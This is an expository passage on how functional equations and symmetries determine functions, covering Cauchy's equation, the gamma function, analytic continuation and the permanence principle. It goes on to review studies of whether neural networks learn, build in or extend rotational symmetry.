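An equivariant function's values at one point of each orbit determine it everywhere. For rotations of the plane about the origin, the orbits are circles, and the half-line from the origin through (1, 0) contains one point of each. *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections* (2022) uses this fact by moving each input to the chosen representative of its orbit before passing it to the network. For the group that contains only "do nothing" and the half-turn from (x, y) to (−x, −y), the representatives can be the points with x > 0, so (−2, 5) becomes (2, −5). The resulting function may not be exactly invariant on the boundary x = 0. For example, (0, 1) and (0, −1) share an orbit, but the condition x > 0 selects neither as the representative.

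The symmetry puts almost no restriction on the values at the representatives. *Equivariant Perturbation in Gomory and Johnson's Infinite Group Problem* (2012) uses this freedom to construct functions. One of its cases, with lengths rescaled, has the identities ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x), which force ψ to be zero at 0 and at ½. Between those points ψ can take any shape, and the identities then determine it on the rest of the line. The paper uses a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 at x = ¼ and falls back to 0 at x = ½. The function sin(2πx) also satisfies both identities, so a learner given them would still need data between 0 and ½ to distinguish the triangle from the sine.

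### Cauchy's equation

Many identities involve no group of transformations. In 1821 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy studied

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y),

which is a functional equation, meaning that its unknown is a whole function. Suppose that it holds for all real numbers and that f(1) = 3. Then f(2) = f(1) + f(1) = 6, and adding more ones gives f(n) = 3n for every positive whole number n. Putting x = y = 0 gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) is 0 and f(−n) is −3n. Two halves make one, so 2f(½) = 3 and f(½) = 1.5. The same reasoning gives f(p/q) = 3p/q for every fraction.

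One known output thus settles infinitely many others, but f(√2) is not among them. No finite amount of adding, subtracting and dividing into equal parts leads from 1 to √2. Consider the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. Because √2 is irrational, each of these numbers has only one such form, and the rule

f(a + b√2) = 3a + cb

satisfies Cauchy's equation on them whatever number c is. Here c is simply f(√2). In 1905 Georg Hamel showed how to extend such rules to all real numbers, using the axiom of choice.

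If f is continuous, c must be 3√2, because the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach √2 and their outputs 4.2, 4.23, 4.242 and so on approach 3√2. Even continuity at a single point, or an upper bound on f over one short interval, is enough to make f(x) = 3x everywhere. If c = 0, the number √2 − 1.4142, which is about 0.000014, has the output −4.2426. On the real line, the graph of every solution other than f(x) = 3x passes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane.

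Small violations of Cauchy's equation can add up. If the target is 3x, the learned function f(x) = 2.99x + 0.01 is correct at x = 1, and f(x + y) always differs from f(x) + f(y) by only 0.01. Yet at x = 1,000 it gives 2,990.01 instead of 3,000, because reaching 1,000 from 1 takes 999 additions, each contributing an error of 0.01. In 1941 Donald Hyers proved that a function which violates the equation by at most ε lies within ε of some exact solution. Here that solution is 2.99x rather than the target 3x.

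The equation also gives f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, and self-correcting programs use these many ways of computing the same output.

### The gamma function

The factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n makes sense only for whole numbers. The gamma function Γ extends it to other numbers, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole n. For positive z, an integral that Leonhard Euler found gives the value of Γ(z). For zero and negative z that integral is infinite, but the functional equation

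Γ(z + 1) = zΓ(z)

reaches most of those inputs. The integral gives Γ(½) = √π, about 1.772. Putting z = −½ in the equation gives Γ(½) = −½ × Γ(−½), so Γ(−½) = −2√π, about −3.545. One more step gives Γ(−3/2), about 2.363.

The method fails at z = 0, because the equation would require Γ(1) = 0 × Γ(0). Since Γ(1) is 1, no number can serve as Γ(0). Γ(−1) cannot have a value either, because Γ(0) would then equal −1 × Γ(−1), and the same reasoning rules out a value at every other negative whole number. An identity that holds for every positive number can therefore be impossible to satisfy at certain other inputs.

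The equation has many other solutions. Let G(z) be Γ(z) multiplied by 1 + 0.1·sin(2πz). The multiplier has the same value at z + 1 as at z, so

G(z + 1) = (1 + 0.1·sin(2πz))·zΓ(z) = zG(z).

At whole numbers the sine is zero, so G gives the correct factorials, but at z = ¼ G is 10% larger than Γ. One can choose any values for 1 ≤ z < 2, and the equation then determines the values at all other positive numbers, just as the values of a rotation-equivariant force along one half-line determine its values elsewhere.

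Choosing Γ requires a further condition. Harald Bohr and Johannes Mollerup published a theorem in 1922 showing that Γ is the only positive function on the positive numbers with f(1) = 1, f(x + 1) = x f(x) and a convex logarithm, meaning one whose slope never decreases.

The proof uses convexity far away and the functional equation to come back. Between n − 1 and n, the average slope of log f is log(n − 1), because f(n)/f(n − 1) = n − 1. Between n and n + 1 it is log n. For x between 0 and 1, convexity puts the average slope between n and n + x somewhere between the two, so

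(n − 1)^x·(n − 1)! ≤ f(n + x) ≤ n^x·(n − 1)!.

Since f(n + x) equals f(x) times the known numbers x, x + 1, …, x + n − 1, dividing the limits on f(n + x) by these numbers gives limits on f(x). For x = ½ and n = 100, the upper limit exceeds the lower by about 0.5%. For n = 10,000 the gap is about 0.005%, and it shrinks to zero as n grows. These limits don't apply to the function G because its logarithm bends downwards around 1.25, 2.25 and so on.

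Someone who knew only the factorials and the functional equation would have no evidence about convexity between the whole numbers. They would have to assume it, and the data would fit G equally well.

### Analytic continuation

An identity between analytic functions that holds in a small region also holds beyond it. A function of a complex variable is analytic if a convergent power series gives its values near each point. According to the identity theorem, two analytic functions on the same connected region are equal throughout it if they agree along even one short curve inside it.

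To see why, let h be the difference between the two functions, and let a be a point on the curve. If h were not zero throughout some disc around a, its power series would start with a term c(z − a)^k with c not zero. Very close to a, this term is larger than all the later ones combined, so h could not be zero there except possibly at a itself. But h is zero along the curve, so it must be zero on a whole disc around a, and a chain of overlapping discs extends this to the rest of the region. The argument fails for the positive whole numbers because they do not accumulate at any point, so it does not prevent Γ and G from both being analytic, agreeing at every positive whole number and differing elsewhere.

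Analytic continuation means extending an analytic function to a larger region. By the theorem, there is at most one way to do this on a given connected region. For example, the series 1 + z + z² + … has a sum only when |z| < 1, where it equals 1/(1 − z). That formula also works when |z| > 1, so the continued function equals −1 at z = 2, though the series has no sum there.

Functional equations persist under analytic continuation. The expression Γ(z + 1) − zΓ(z) is analytic and equals zero for positive z, so it must be zero wherever the continued function is defined. Similarly, sin²z + cos²z = 1 extends from real to complex z. For an analytic target function, the truth premise can therefore be proved rather than assumed, provided that the identity held exactly in the original region.

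A network built from the smooth function tanh is analytic, so by the theorem, if it satisfies f(x + 2π) = f(x) exactly on even a short interval, it must satisfy it everywhere. But if the network takes a single number x as input, its output approaches a constant as x grows, and a repeating function that approaches a constant must be constant. So unless the network's output never changes, it cannot satisfy the identity exactly on any interval. It can still come very close on the training window and fail completely further out.

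Continuation can also give different values along different routes. If z starts at 1, with square root 1, and moves anticlockwise round the unit circle, the root turns through half the angle that z does, so at z = −1 it is i. Going clockwise from 1 to −1 gives −i instead. Zero is a branch point here: a circuit round it changes the value. The identity f(z)² = z holds along both routes, but it does not determine the value at −1, since both i and −i satisfy it. By the monodromy theorem, two routes lead to the same value if one can be slid into the other without crossing a place where continuation fails. This is not possible for the two half-circles, because 0 lies between them.

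Sometimes an identity proves that no continuation exists. The series f(z) = z + z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + … converges inside the unit circle and satisfies f(z) = z + f(z²). As z approaches 1 along the real line, the sum grows without limit. The same must happen as z approaches −1 along the real line, because z² then approaches 1. Repeating the argument gives the same behaviour at i and −i, and eventually at a dense set of points on the circle. The function therefore has no analytic extension past any part of the circle.

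A unique continuation may still be useless in practice, because uniqueness depends on exact values. An error of 10⁻⁶·z³⁰ is at most a millionth in size for |z| up to 1, but it exceeds 1,000 at z = 2. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that approximate values on a set of points generally imply "no bounds whatsoever" on the value at a point outside it. For any number M, some polynomial stays within the permitted error on the set and equals M at the outside point.

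A limit on the function's size makes continuation possible again. Suppose that two candidates differ by at most ε when |z| ≤ 1 and by at most 1 when |z| < R. Trefethen shows that in between they differ by at most ε^α, where

α = 1 − log|z| / log R.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, R = 4 and |z| = 2, α is ½, so six correct digits become three. The limit on size excludes the error 10⁻⁶·z³⁰, which would be about a trillion at |z| = 4. In other regions the loss is far worse, even with this limit. In a strip two units wide, getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π from one end requires knowing the values across that end to about 45,000 digits. The classical method, which steps along a chain of overlapping discs, loses accuracy faster still.

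A functional equation can extend values to new inputs while magnifying errors much less. An error of 10⁻⁶ in Γ(½) becomes an error of 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Γ(−½), because Γ(−½) is just Γ(½) divided by −½. The identity f(x + 2π) = f(x) does not magnify errors.

### The principle of permanence

Before these distinctions were clear, some nineteenth-century mathematicians extended arithmetic to new kinds of number by requiring its identities to keep holding. The British mathematician George Peacock wrote in 1833 that equivalent algebraic forms "must continue to be equivalent, whatever those symbols denote" (quoted in Toader, 2024, *Permanence as a Principle of Practice*). *Algebra* (2025) gives the example xᵐ·xⁿ = xᵐ⁺ⁿ. For positive whole exponents, one can check this by counting factors. Peacock's principle extends it to any exponents, which also settles what the new powers mean. The power x^½ times itself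 must be x, so x^½ is a square root of x, and x⁰ must be 1 if x is not zero.

Mathematicians could define x^½ so that the identity held, because x^½ had no earlier meaning. Developers cannot do this with fish or photographs, where the correct answer is already fixed. The number of salmon that passed the sonar, for example, is the same whichever identity the developers would like to use.

Peacock advised caution, because some identities depend on the values for which they first held. But Augustus De Morgan treated the principle as a necessary truth and even used it in proofs. Ada Lovelace, who corresponded with him, was not convinced. She remarked that this extension of algebra ought to lead to another for three-dimensional geometry, and perhaps to more.

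In 1867 the German mathematician Hermann Hankel restated Peacock's idea as the principle of the permanence of formal laws. He wanted new number systems to keep the laws of arithmetic as far as possible, but warned against applying the principle "without exception and universally". Toader (2026), in *Hankel's principle as an anti-Kantian program*, interprets this to mean that Hankel was willing to give up a law when the reasons for dropping it outweighed those for keeping it. In 1916 Alfred Pringsheim proposed a stricter version, in which the rules for the old numbers carry over to the new ones almost by logical necessity, since otherwise calculation would fall into confusion.

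Hans Hahn replied in 1919 that the old rules do not even determine a single extension. His example, which Toader sets out, concerns when two fractions are equal. The usual rule is that b/a = b′/a′ when ba′ = ab′. Hahn's alternative also requires b to leave the same remainder on division by a as b′ leaves on division by a′. For fractions that stand for whole numbers, such as 6/3 and 4/2, every remainder is zero, so the two rules give the same result. For 1/3 and 2/6 the remainders are 1 and 2, so the fractions are equal under the usual rule but not under Hahn's. Both rules extend a rule that works for whole numbers, just as Γ and G extend the factorial. Hahn restored uniqueness by also requiring multiplication and division in the new system to be reversible. Then 3x = 1 can have only one solution, so 1/3 and 2/6 must be equal.

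Two identities can also conflict when both are extended to new inputs. The rule √a·√b = √(ab) holds for positive numbers if √ means the positive root. It fails for −4 and −9 under the usual convention, since √−4·√−9 = 2i × 3i = −6, while √36 = 6. In his 1770 algebra textbook, Euler wrote that √−2 multiplied by √−3 gives √6, and later writers called this a blunder. Martínez, in *Euler's “Mistake”?*, argues that Euler was consistent, because for him every square root had two values. Then ±2i times ±3i gives both 6 and −6, the two square roots of 36. But √a·√a also gives both a and −a, so keeping the product rule for roots means that the exponent rule a^½·a^½ = a no longer holds as an equation between single numbers.

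Analytic continuation explains where the minus sign comes from. If 4 and 9 each turn anticlockwise through half a circle around zero, they become −4 and −9, and their roots turn through a quarter-circle to 2i and 3i. The product 36 makes a full circle, so its root goes from 6 to −6, and the rule √a·√b = √(ab) holds all the way. It fails only when the root of 36 is taken to be 6, by convention, instead of the continued value −6.

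Quaternions broke a more basic law. William Rowan Hamilton was looking for a way to multiply lines in three-dimensional space, and at first he expected to keep both commutativity, ab = ba, and distributivity, a(b + c) = ab + ac. In 1843 he settled on numbers with three units i, j and k, each with square −1, and with ij = k but ji = −k. A short calculation shows the difficulty with keeping commutativity. By the distributive law,

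(i − j)(i + j) = i² + ij − ji − j² = ij − ji.

If ij and ji were equal, the product (i − j)(i + j) would be zero. Then either j would equal i or −i, or two non-zero numbers would multiply to zero, which never happens in ordinary arithmetic. In the quaternions the product is 2k. Other familiar facts fail along with commutativity. For example, x² = −1 has many more than two solutions.

Hamilton chose to keep distributivity, but Hankel saw that one could choose differently. Toader notes that Hankel discussed a system by Hermann Scheffler in which multiplication is commutative but not generally distributive. The mathematician Hermann Schubert, by contrast, believed that the laws of arithmetic admit no exceptions. He agreed that quaternions were valuable in geometry and mechanics, but refused to count them as numbers because they broke those laws.

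## Whether a network extends a symmetry it saw only in part

The learning premise requires the learned function to obey the identity at the new input. Some architectures guarantee this for a chosen symmetry, but an ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from examples, and real data often show it only in part. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child seeing toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few. They asked whether a network trained on some classes in every pose, and on others in only some poses, will recognise those other classes in the poses missing from their training examples.

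### The missing upright digit

Perin and Deny added rotated copies of every image to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using equal steps around the circle. With eight steps, each image appears at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. They then removed the upright images of one digit, say the 5s, from the training set. The network saw 5s at seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight, and then had to classify the upright 5s.

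They tried three architectures: a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next; a convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. All three did about as well on held-out images in familiar poses as on their training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose.

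Perin and Deny trained networks for more than 1,000 passes through the data, because some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. The longer training made no difference. Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of rotation angles, and with enough of them the networks succeeded.

An upright 5 is a 5, so the truth premise holds, and the networks handled the other rotations of 5s well, so the connection premise largely holds too. The errors must therefore come mostly from a failure of the learning premise. This is slightly less clear for 6 and 9. The test used each of the ten digits in turn as the incomplete class, and an upside-down 6 looks much like an upright 9, so wrong answers for those two digits may be due to the labels.

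### Why the missing pose is hard

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the coefficients αᵢ make the prediction correct on all of them. As a network's layers grow wider, with the usual scaling of the weights, its average prediction over random initial weights approaches that of kernel regression. The architecture fixes the kernel before training begins, and training does not change it.

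Suppose we have two digits with N rotations each. We label the images of one digit +1 and those of the other −1, and place them around a circle, alternating between the two digits. In the ideal case, the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are. The matrix K of all the similarities is then circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place. Its eigenvectors are waves around the circle, and the Fourier transform of a single row gives its eigenvalues λ.

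The labels alternate between +1 and −1, so they form the fastest of these waves. Call its eigenvalue λ_N. If one image is left out of training, the error of kernel regression there is the matching entry of K⁻¹y, where y is the list of all labels, divided by the matching diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Because y is an eigenvector, the first quantity is 1/λ_N in size. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all equal, so each equals the average of 1/λ over all the waves. The size of the error is therefore

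ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote that average. The prediction has the correct sign as long as ε is less than 1.

The smallest example has two digits, each upright and upside down. Let a be the similarity between images of different digits and b the similarity between an image and its own upside-down copy. One row of K is (1, a, b, a), and the eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b. The last of these is λ_N. For a missing image whose correct label is +1, the formula gives:

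| Similarity to the other digit, a | Similarity to its own upside-down copy, b | Error ε | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the missing image resembles the wrong digit more than it resembles its own copy, and the prediction is badly wrong. Perin and Deny give the example of an upside-down 4, which may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Separating the two digits (second row) makes the prediction barely correct, while making the copies more alike (third row) makes it correct by a comfortable margin.

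Using more angles has a similar effect to increasing b, since each image then has close neighbours in its own orbit. In the formula, the extra angles add waves with very small eigenvalues, which makes the average of 1/λ large. To succeed, the network therefore needs well-separated classes and densely sampled orbits. It gets the missing 5 right because that image looks similar to a training image of a 5 at a slightly different angle. It can do this without having learned that rotation leaves labels unchanged.

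If the architecture has the symmetry built in, it treats an image and its rotated copies as identical, so b is 1 and the eigenvalue 1 − b is zero. The inverse of the eigenvalue is then infinite, so the error is zero.

Real digits do not alternate around a circle, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K along its diagonals to make it circulant. They say that nothing justifies this step in advance. Still, the formula tracked both the exact kernel error and the errors of an ordinary trained network across many pairs of digits. An extended version with all ten digits and 13 handwritten examples of each roughly reproduced how a trained network's accuracy rose with the number of angles.

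The theory did less well on convolutional networks that average their last layer over all positions. Their architecture guarantees invariance only to shifts, yet they had remarkably low, though nonzero, errors on the missing rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that these networks pick up local details that an image shares with its rotated copies. With filters that do not overlap, the networks failed on some pairs. A convolutional network with an ordinary last layer did not generalise well even to missing shifts, although each of its convolutional layers respects them.

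Perin and Deny's tests with digits show that seeing a rotation in nine classes is not generally enough for a network to extend it to the tenth. They also conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture does not contain, but the experiments cannot establish this. The theory assumes a fixed kernel, and networks outside that regime change their measure of similarity as they learn. Perin and Deny acknowledge that such networks, or ones trained on richer images, might learn some symmetries.

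### Rare classes and drifting data

Earlier experiments had found that learned invariance depends on how many examples of each class a network sees. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and five in the smallest. They rotated every image by a random angle, so the data as a whole contained many rotations. When new images were rotated, the trained networks' label probabilities changed little for the large classes and progressively more for smaller ones. The same pattern appeared with two other transformations, which changed the background brightness and the stroke thickness.

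Showing the rare classes more often helped somewhat but did not close the gap. Repeating the same images adds no new angles, and a control experiment confirmed that this lack of variety matters. Every class in the control had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes had only more transformed versions of them, but the network was still less invariant on the smaller classes.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remedy this by training a second model to generate the transformations and applying them to images from the rare classes. The model learned to change backgrounds and stroke thickness, and it made the classifiers more invariant in those classes. They did not try it on rotation because they knew of no such model that had learned to rotate images.

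Even a network trained on every transformed version of its inputs may learn an invariance that holds only near the training data. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained perceptrons on digits at all four quarter-turns. Training on randomly rotated copies (data augmentation) gave an accuracy of 94.0%, close to the 94.6% of a network with the symmetry built in. But the augmented network's raw outputs, before conversion into probabilities, changed a great deal between orientations. It scored 98.6 on a measure of that change, and the built-in network scored zero. The augmented network had in effect learned separate features for each orientation, all of which led to the right label.

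They then blended the digits gradually into pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a slight blend, while the built-in invariance held. Invariance also held in a third network, which was trained with a penalty on any difference between its raw outputs for an image and for its rotated copy. However, the penalty lowered accuracy on the original digits to 87.9%, because it made the network less sensitive to changes of every kind, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

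### Evidence that invariance carries over

*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that augmentation can make an ensemble exactly equivariant on every possible input and at every moment of training, even though its individual members are not. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random weights. The theorem assumes a finite group (such as the four quarter-turns), a training set that contains every transformed copy of every example, and an average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks.

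The invariant case shows why, at least for simple perceptrons. Rotating two images by the same angle leaves their kernel similarity unchanged. Rotating the test image clockwise therefore has the same effect on the prediction as rotating every training image anticlockwise by the same angle. But the augmented training set already contains all the rotated copies with the same labels, so rotating it gives back the same set, and the prediction cannot change.

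Finite ensembles come close to this. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to compute the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid is rotated. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8% of a typical energy as the grid was rotated, compared with 82% for individual networks. They also trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same label to an average of 3.85 of the four orientations, compared with 3.41 for augmentation without an ensemble.

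The networks could output only names of clothes, so even a perfectly invariant ensemble would have labelled every digit incorrectly.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the theorem to networks of finite width, to random augmentation and to compact groups, which include continuous rotations. The distribution of initial weights must be symmetric, as it usually is with Gaussian weights, and the architecture must not favour one orientation, as a convolutional filter with a lopsided shape does. If both conditions hold, every possible outcome of training has an equally likely rotated counterpart, and their asymmetries cancel in the average. The result applies to the average over all possible outcomes, which a handful of networks only approximates.

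A single network can also carry a learned invariance to new objects. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, pasted photographs of objects onto natural backgrounds and applied 18 kinds of transformation, including rotation, blur and changes of colour. They trained a separate network on each kind. They measured invariance as the distance between a network's internal representations of two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance for random pairs of images, so zero means complete invariance.

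The average score was 0.14 on the training objects and 0.15 on objects the networks had never seen, so almost all of the invariance carried over. Networks trained without transformations scored 0.42 on those new objects. On random patterns of pixels, the networks trained with transformations scored 0.57 and those trained without them scored 0.68, so the effect was weak. Networks trained on random patterns scored 0.44 on new random patterns but 0.24 on the photographed objects, so distance from the training data does not fully explain the results. Some kinds of image seem to make invariance easier whatever the network learned from.

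### What accounts for the different results

The ensemble theorem and the failure on the missing digit follow from the same theory, but they involve different training sets. Averaging networks would not recover the upright 5, because kernel regression already gives the average prediction of infinitely many wide networks. Gerken and Kessel's argument requires a training set that looks the same after a rotation, and removing the upright 5s destroys this property. Rotating the incomplete set by 45° moves the gap to another angle, so the original and rotated sets differ and no longer have to give the same predictions.

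Speicher and colleagues' training data had no such gap. Each of their networks saw its transformation applied to all the training objects, in 50,000 images of at most 61 objects, so the sampling was far denser than eight rotations. The new objects never appeared in training. In Perin and Deny's test, by contrast, the training data included the upright pose for every digit except 5, which gave the networks some reason to treat an upright pose as evidence against a 5. Zhou and colleagues found weak invariance without a gap at one particular angle, so the gap cannot be the whole explanation, but it probably made the digit test harder.

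Architecture may also contribute. Moskalev and colleagues used perceptrons, whereas Speicher and colleagues mainly used a convolutional network that averages over positions at the end, like the one that did unusually well in Perin and Deny's tests. But Speicher and colleagues report similar results for other architectures.

The studies also measure different things. A classifier is correct whenever its largest output is for the right class, so its accuracy can be high even when its raw outputs vary widely between orientations. A relative distance of 0.15 indicates substantial but not exact invariance. These findings give a developer the most reason to trust a learned symmetry when training covered the whole range of transformations for many varied examples and the new inputs resemble those examples. They give much less reason when training left out part of the range for one class, even if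 it covered the whole range for every other class.

### Learning the rotation itself

A network could handle rotations it never saw in training by learning what a small rotation does and repeating it. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tested this on blue digits over random checkerboards. The training images were rotated by −72°, −36°, 0°, 36° and 72°, and the test used all ten multiples of 36°. They left out the digit 9 to avoid confusion with 6.

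An encoder turns each picture x into a list of 70 numbers, E(x). A matrix φ, the operator, is meant to do to this list what a 36° turn does to the picture. Writing T for the turn, the aim is

E(Tᵏx) = φᵏE(x).

Each training example uses two copies of a digit, each turned by a known number of steps. The method applies the inverse of φ to each copy's list once for every step that copy was turned, and penalises any difference between the results. A classifier learns to identify the digit from the corrected lists. Another penalty pushes φ⁷⁰ towards the identity matrix. This builds in the assumption that 70 steps return the digit to its starting position.

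At test time, a digit rotated by 144° needs four inverse steps, although no training image was rotated by more than two. The encoder must still satisfy the equation at 144°, which the training data do not guarantee, but the matrix gives a definite rule for extending to larger rotations. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two directions of rotation.

| Rotation | In training | No operator | Learned operator, angle given | Learned operator, angle inferred |
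|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes | 77.3 | 96.1 | 85.4 |
| ±36° | yes | 78.7 | 96.1 | 87.4 |
| ±72° | yes | 74.8 | 96.2 | 87.3 |
| ±108° | no | 31.2 | 95.9 | 86.5 |
| ±144° | no | 25.7 | 95.5 | 86.5 |
| 180° | no | 25.6 | 95.7 | 86.7 |

For the last column, the method was not given the angle. It tried every number of steps and chose the one whose result lay closest to any of 2,000 stored reference examples. This search lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, and by hardly any more outside the training range than inside it. With a hand-built operator instead of a learned one, the search found the correct angle for about 72% of images and the correct digit for 87%, so the digit was often correct even when the angle was wrong.

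After training on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, the method also classified most digits that had moved in both directions at once. But the learned operator was less stable for large horizontal shifts. Even when the method was given the shift, accuracy fell from about 96% to about 84% at the far end of the range.

Dinh and Deny know of no theory that predicts how far beyond the training range a learned operator stays accurate, and nobody has shown that such methods scale to large, complex image collections. For flat digits, one linear layer before the operator was enough. When an object turns in depth, some of its surfaces go out of view and others appear, and it is unclear how many layers would be needed before the operator or what form the operator should take. Training also required knowing how far each image had turned, and ordinary photographs do not include that information.

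### Objects in unusual poses

Everyday objects are harder to recognise when they are rotated in depth. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without any background, both upright and rotated in three dimensions. They asked people and models to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. Five strong image networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People scored 98.9% on the rotated objects with unlimited time, but 69.8% when they saw the picture for 40 milliseconds.

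The choice of pictures was somewhat biased against the networks. Nearly half of the turned poses were ones that another image network, EfficientNet, had misidentified, and its wrong answer was used as the second name. On the turned poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks still averaged only 80.0%. Ollikka and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained on rotated images did well on rotation in the plane of the picture but not on rotation in depth, so learning invariance to one group of rotations did not make them invariant to a larger one.

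Models that take both images and text varied widely on the same turned objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% and GPT-4o 84.8%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7%, about as good as people. Because Gemini did so well, a general limit on neural networks cannot explain the failures. Without Gemini's training data, it is impossible to tell whether it extended a symmetry or had simply seen more objects from more angles. These models date from 2024, and their scores may be a poor guide to how their successors perform.

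Most newer tests require models to identify an object's rotation rather than name the object. *RotBench* (2025) found that the stronger models could identify upside-down photographs, but none reliably distinguished a quarter-turn from a three-quarter turn. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given two pictures of an object turned 15° between them and got the direction and angle right for only one of the directions tested. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models were 84.2% accurate at detecting whether an object had turned, but averaged 37.1% on whether the turn passed 90°. That is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%.

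These questions test something closer to equivariance than to invariance. A model can do badly on them and still name every object correctly, because a representation that is fully invariant to rotation contains no information about the angle.

Recognising a whole scene from a new viewpoint is closer to the original problem, because the correct answer stays the same while the picture changes. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right scene every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% of the time when it changed, with chance at 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% from the new viewpoints. When the wrong options differed more from the right one, the scores rose to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so at least part of the difficulty was telling similar scenes apart after the viewpoint changed.

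## Building a symmetry in or leaving it to be learned

Networks often fail to extend a symmetry that their training data showed only in part, but developers who already know the symmetry can impose it. Some methods make f(gx) = g f(x) hold exactly on every input, so the learning premise holds on new inputs too. Other methods only encourage the identity during training. Neither kind of method guarantees the truth premise or the connection premise.

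### Weight sharing and group convolution

Suppose that a filter responds to edges, and let x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ be its responses to a photograph when the filter is upright and after one, two and three quarter-turns. If the photograph itself makes a quarter-turn, each response moves one place along and the last moves to the front. A general linear layer from these four numbers to four new ones has 16 weights. For the outputs to move along whenever the inputs do, the weight from xⱼ to output i can depend only on i − j, counting round from 3 to 0. That leaves four weights:

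yᵢ = w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₂xᵢ₋₂ + w₃xᵢ₋₃.

This is a small group convolution, the type of layer that Cohen and Welling introduced. On whole images, the layer shares its weights across positions as well as orientations. For a general finite group the formula is

y(g) = Σₕ w(h⁻¹g) x(h).

The weight sharing in a group convolution does not exclude any linear equivariant layer. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks with Equivariance, Locality* (2024) restates the known result that every linear equivariant map between signals on a compact group is a group convolution. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) proves a similar result for signals on other spaces, such as the sphere.

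The nonlinear steps between the layers must preserve the symmetry too. Applying one function to each number separately preserves it if the symmetry only moves numbers around, but can break it if the numbers are components of a vector that the symmetry rotates. For example, the common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves the vector (0, 1) unchanged. Rotating that vector by a half-turn gives (0, −1), which ReLU should also leave unchanged to preserve the symmetry, but it returns (0, 0).

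Networks that respect rotations in three dimensions can require a lot of computation. They sort their features by angular order, where order 0 is a plain number, order 1 is a vector and higher orders describe finer directional patterns. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the computation needed to multiply such features grows, in the simplest implementation, as the sixth power of the highest order kept. Developers therefore keep only low orders, which can exclude the correct function. Abbott and colleagues fitted MACE, an equivariant network, to electronic properties of one slightly distorted gold crystal and tested it on 99 others. Some components of these properties had a higher order than the features the network kept. MACE either could not fit these components at all, or fitted them on the first crystal and often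 did no better than predicting zero on the rest. It generalised well when it kept every order up to the highest in the properties being predicted.

### Averaging over the group

Group averaging imposes a symmetry on a network that lacks it. Let f predict a force in the plane from a picture x. The method runs f on all four quarter-turns of the picture, turns each prediction back, and takes the mean:

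Qf(x) = ¼ Σ g⁻¹f(gx).

| Turn g, anticlockwise | Prediction f(gx) | Prediction turned back |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Quarter | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.1) |
| Half | (−1.2, 0.1) | (1.2, −0.1) |
| Three-quarter | (0.2, −1.0) | (1.0, 0.2) |

The mean is (1.0, 0.05). If the original picture is first rotated by a quarter-turn, f receives the same four pictures in a different order, and the mean becomes (−0.05, 1.0), exactly a quarter-turn from the first answer. This works for any f, however badly it breaks the symmetry.

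Now suppose that the true force on the upright picture is (1.0, 0.2). Averaging lowers the mean squared error over the four orientations from 0.065 to 0.0225. But the network's prediction for the upright picture was exactly right, and averaging raises its squared error from zero to 0.0225. The method satisfies the learning premise by spreading the errors over the orbit, so it can make the one correct output wrong.

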